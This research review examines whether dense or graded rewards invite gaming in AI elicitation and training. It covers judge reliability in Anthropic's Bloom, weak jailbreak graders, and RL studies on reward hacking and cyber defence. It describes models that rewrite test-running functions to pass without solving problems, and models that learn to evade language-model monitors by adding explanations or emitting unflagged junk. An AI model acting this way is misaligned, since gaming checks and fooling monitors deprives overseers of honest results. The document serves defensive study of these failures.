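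Transluce had met a similar problem a year earlier with other groups' public graders. In their September 2025 work on jailbreaking, Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt found that these graders accepted historical information as harmful advice and were too easy to game for use in training. A historical account can be detailed and on the right subject without helping anyone cause harm. Such a grader might still be adequate for comparing models on a fixed set of prompts if few of the responses are historical, but an investigator trained on it could learn to elicit almost only historical accounts.

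### Scores that nobody trains on

Bloom, Anthropic's auditing tool, puts much less pressure on its judge, because no model trains on the scores. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, have a judge give each simulated conversation a score $s_i$ from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears. For $n$ conversations, the elicitation rate is the share that score at least 7:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge 7].$$

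This rate is an average over many scenarios, unlike the elicitation probability, which is defined for a single prompt. Gupta and colleagues measured the rate for four behaviors in 16 models, using three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of behavior and model.

The threshold discards most of the scale, so a model that scores 6 in every conversation has the same 0% rate as a model that always scores 1. An investigator rewarded with the thresholded score would face the same ties as with a yes-or-no verdict. The threshold makes more sense for measurement, because the judge agreed with people most at the two ends of the scale.

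Gupta and colleagues checked this agreement by scoring 40 transcripts by hand and comparing 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. They had revised the judge's instructions to address failures of these two models, which probably helped both. The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviors, and three or four transcripts per behavior are far too few to reveal a gap like the one about ice. They also grouped scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10), and found the judge less reliable in the middle. So a score of 6 or 7, where one point decides the outcome, is less trustworthy than a 2 or a 10.

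They also had judges score the same 50 transcripts five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably. The steadier judge is preferable for measurement, but in training an investigator can learn to exploit a mistake the judge makes every time, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out.

Bloom's results also depend on the model that talks to the target. To test the tool, Gupta and colleagues gave ten models hidden instructions to behave oddly and compared them with the same models without those instructions. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the one instructed to do so. When GPT-5 conducted the conversations, a model told to become steadily more enthusiastic scored only about 1 point above its ordinary version, compared with about 6 points when other models conducted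 them. A low elicitation rate may therefore reflect a weak conversation partner, even if the judge is accurate.

Skapars and Manino's method, which builds on Bloom, searches for high scores, and it raised the judge's ratings for self-harm almost to the maximum. A rubric that was good enough for Bloom's ordinary conversations may be inadequate when a search is maximizing the score, and would then need the kind of repair that Chowdhury and colleagues made.

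### Whether density invites gaming

Each of these projects used its own judge and search, so their reports can't show whether a finer-grained score makes gaming worse. Controlled studies in two other fields have compared dense and sparse rewards.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small Qwen model with GRPO to solve programming problems. The model could replace the function that ran the tests and so pass without solving the problem. The sparse reward gave full credit only for passing every test, and the dense reward gave credit in proportion to the number of tests passed.

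By the end of training, the model cheated about as much with either reward. Cheating took over slightly later with the dense reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. GRPO's formula suggests why there might be a delay. If one of 16 attempts cheats and gets full credit while the others score zero, the cheat has an advantage of +3.9. If five of the others get partial credit for passing 60% of the tests, its advantage falls to +2.2. Wong and colleagues found that the first 50 cheats in a run did have smaller advantages under the dense reward. Partial credit slightly weakened the reinforcement of cheating, but cheating still earned full credit.

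Two runs with the dense reward failed in another way, and one of them had no loophole to exploit. The model's responses suddenly grew longer until they all hit the length limit. Wong and colleagues think that partial credit sometimes gave partly correct solutions a more negative advantage than these long, useless responses.

However, a response that meets four of a judge's six criteria may be no closer to the behavior, whereas passing six out of ten tests is real progress on a programming problem. Another of their experiments is more relevant to judges because its graded signal came from a fallible monitor. The monitor was either a language model or a classifier that read the learner's activations, and the learner lost reward when the monitor flagged cheating.

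Wong and colleagues compared three ways of using the monitor's score in training: a graded penalty proportional to the score, a penalty applied only above a threshold, and dropping flagged responses without a penalty. More finely graded and heavier penalties suppressed cheating more, but 40% of runs collapsed with the graded penalty at its highest weight. In those runs, the model stopped solving problems and wrote whatever the monitor did not flag, such as a single line of code unrelated to the task. This is the study's best evidence that a graded score can lead a model to game the monitor. But the graded penalty also made up more of the total reward, so the harm may have come from its size rather than its gradation.

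A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it held up. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that were equally or more accurate. With the 90% monitor, the average reward was about 0.8 for a cheat and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, and because the monitor's errors were random, the model could not improve its odds of getting away with a cheat.

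When the model trained against a language model judge, the share of its cheats followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the judge was more likely to miss these cheats. In the first three runs, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, also dropped by 30% to 34% on the same responses. Several elicitation experiments used a second judge to check their success rates. This result suggests that such a check gives only partial protection, and that people should also label some of the final responses.

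All the judges had scored about the same beforehand, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy. Letting the judge reason first helped one model and hurt another. An auditor choosing a judge would learn more by testing it on responses from late in a training run than by comparing its verdicts with human labels on ordinary responses.

Easier problems also reduced cheating. At the start, the model could solve 20% of the standard problems and 49% of an easier set. With no monitor, every run on the standard problems learned to cheat, but only 60% of runs on the easier set did. Doubling the length of training did not change this. If the same holds for elicitation, a curriculum could reduce cheating as well as prevent stalls, because an investigator that often succeeds at the real task has less to gain from the judge's mistakes.

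These experiments used one 4-billion-parameter model, which wrote the text that the monitor read. An investigator, by contrast, has to fool a judge by finding a prompt that gets the target to write something misleading. That may be harder than writing it directly, but the ice example suggests that it can be easy enough. The programming model also succeeded often from the start, so its sparse reward was always more informative than a verdict on a rare behavior.

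The second study favors sparse rewards more clearly. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to defend simulated computer networks against an attacker. They evaluated every agent by how many machines the attacker had compromised at each step, regardless of the agent's training reward. The simulators were Yawning Titan, with networks of 2 to 50 machines, and MiniCAGE, with 13. The table gives the average count (lower is better) and, for MiniCAGE, also the average over the worst 5% of episodes.

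| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: credit for a clean network | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse: credit for a clean network, penalty for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse: penalty for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense: penalty for each compromised machine | 6.29 | – | – |
| Dense: many penalties, including for costly actions | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

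On Yawning Titan, both sparse rewards that gave credit for a clean network did much better than the dense ones. In the 50-machine network with the attacker moving first, each of these sparse rewards produced the best possible defense in all 25 runs, and the dense rewards never did. The simpler dense reward nearly matches the count used for evaluation, so measuring the wrong thing probably doesn't explain its poor result. The agents seem to have settled on mediocre strategies rather than gaming the reward.

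The advantage was small on MiniCAGE, and the dense reward was better in the worst episodes. Sparsity alone wasn't enough, since the reward that penalized only the worst outcome came last on both simulators. As the agent improves, that outcome becomes rare and the reward no longer gives it useful feedback.

Bates and colleagues don't claim that sparse rewards are always better. They point out that each episode begins with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent earns reward from its first steps and only has to learn to keep earning it. An investigator looking for a rare behavior gets refusals at first and may never earn any reward. The investigator meets the study's condition only once it succeeds fairly often, for example against a weakened copy of the target.

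That would also be a good starting point for testing how reward density affects elicitation. An auditor could train some investigators on a judge's graded score and others on the same score converted to pass or fail at a threshold. Both groups would start with a weakened target so that neither stalls. At intervals during training, people would label a sample of the responses the judge accepted. If false acceptances rose faster with the graded score, the finer reward would be the likely cause.
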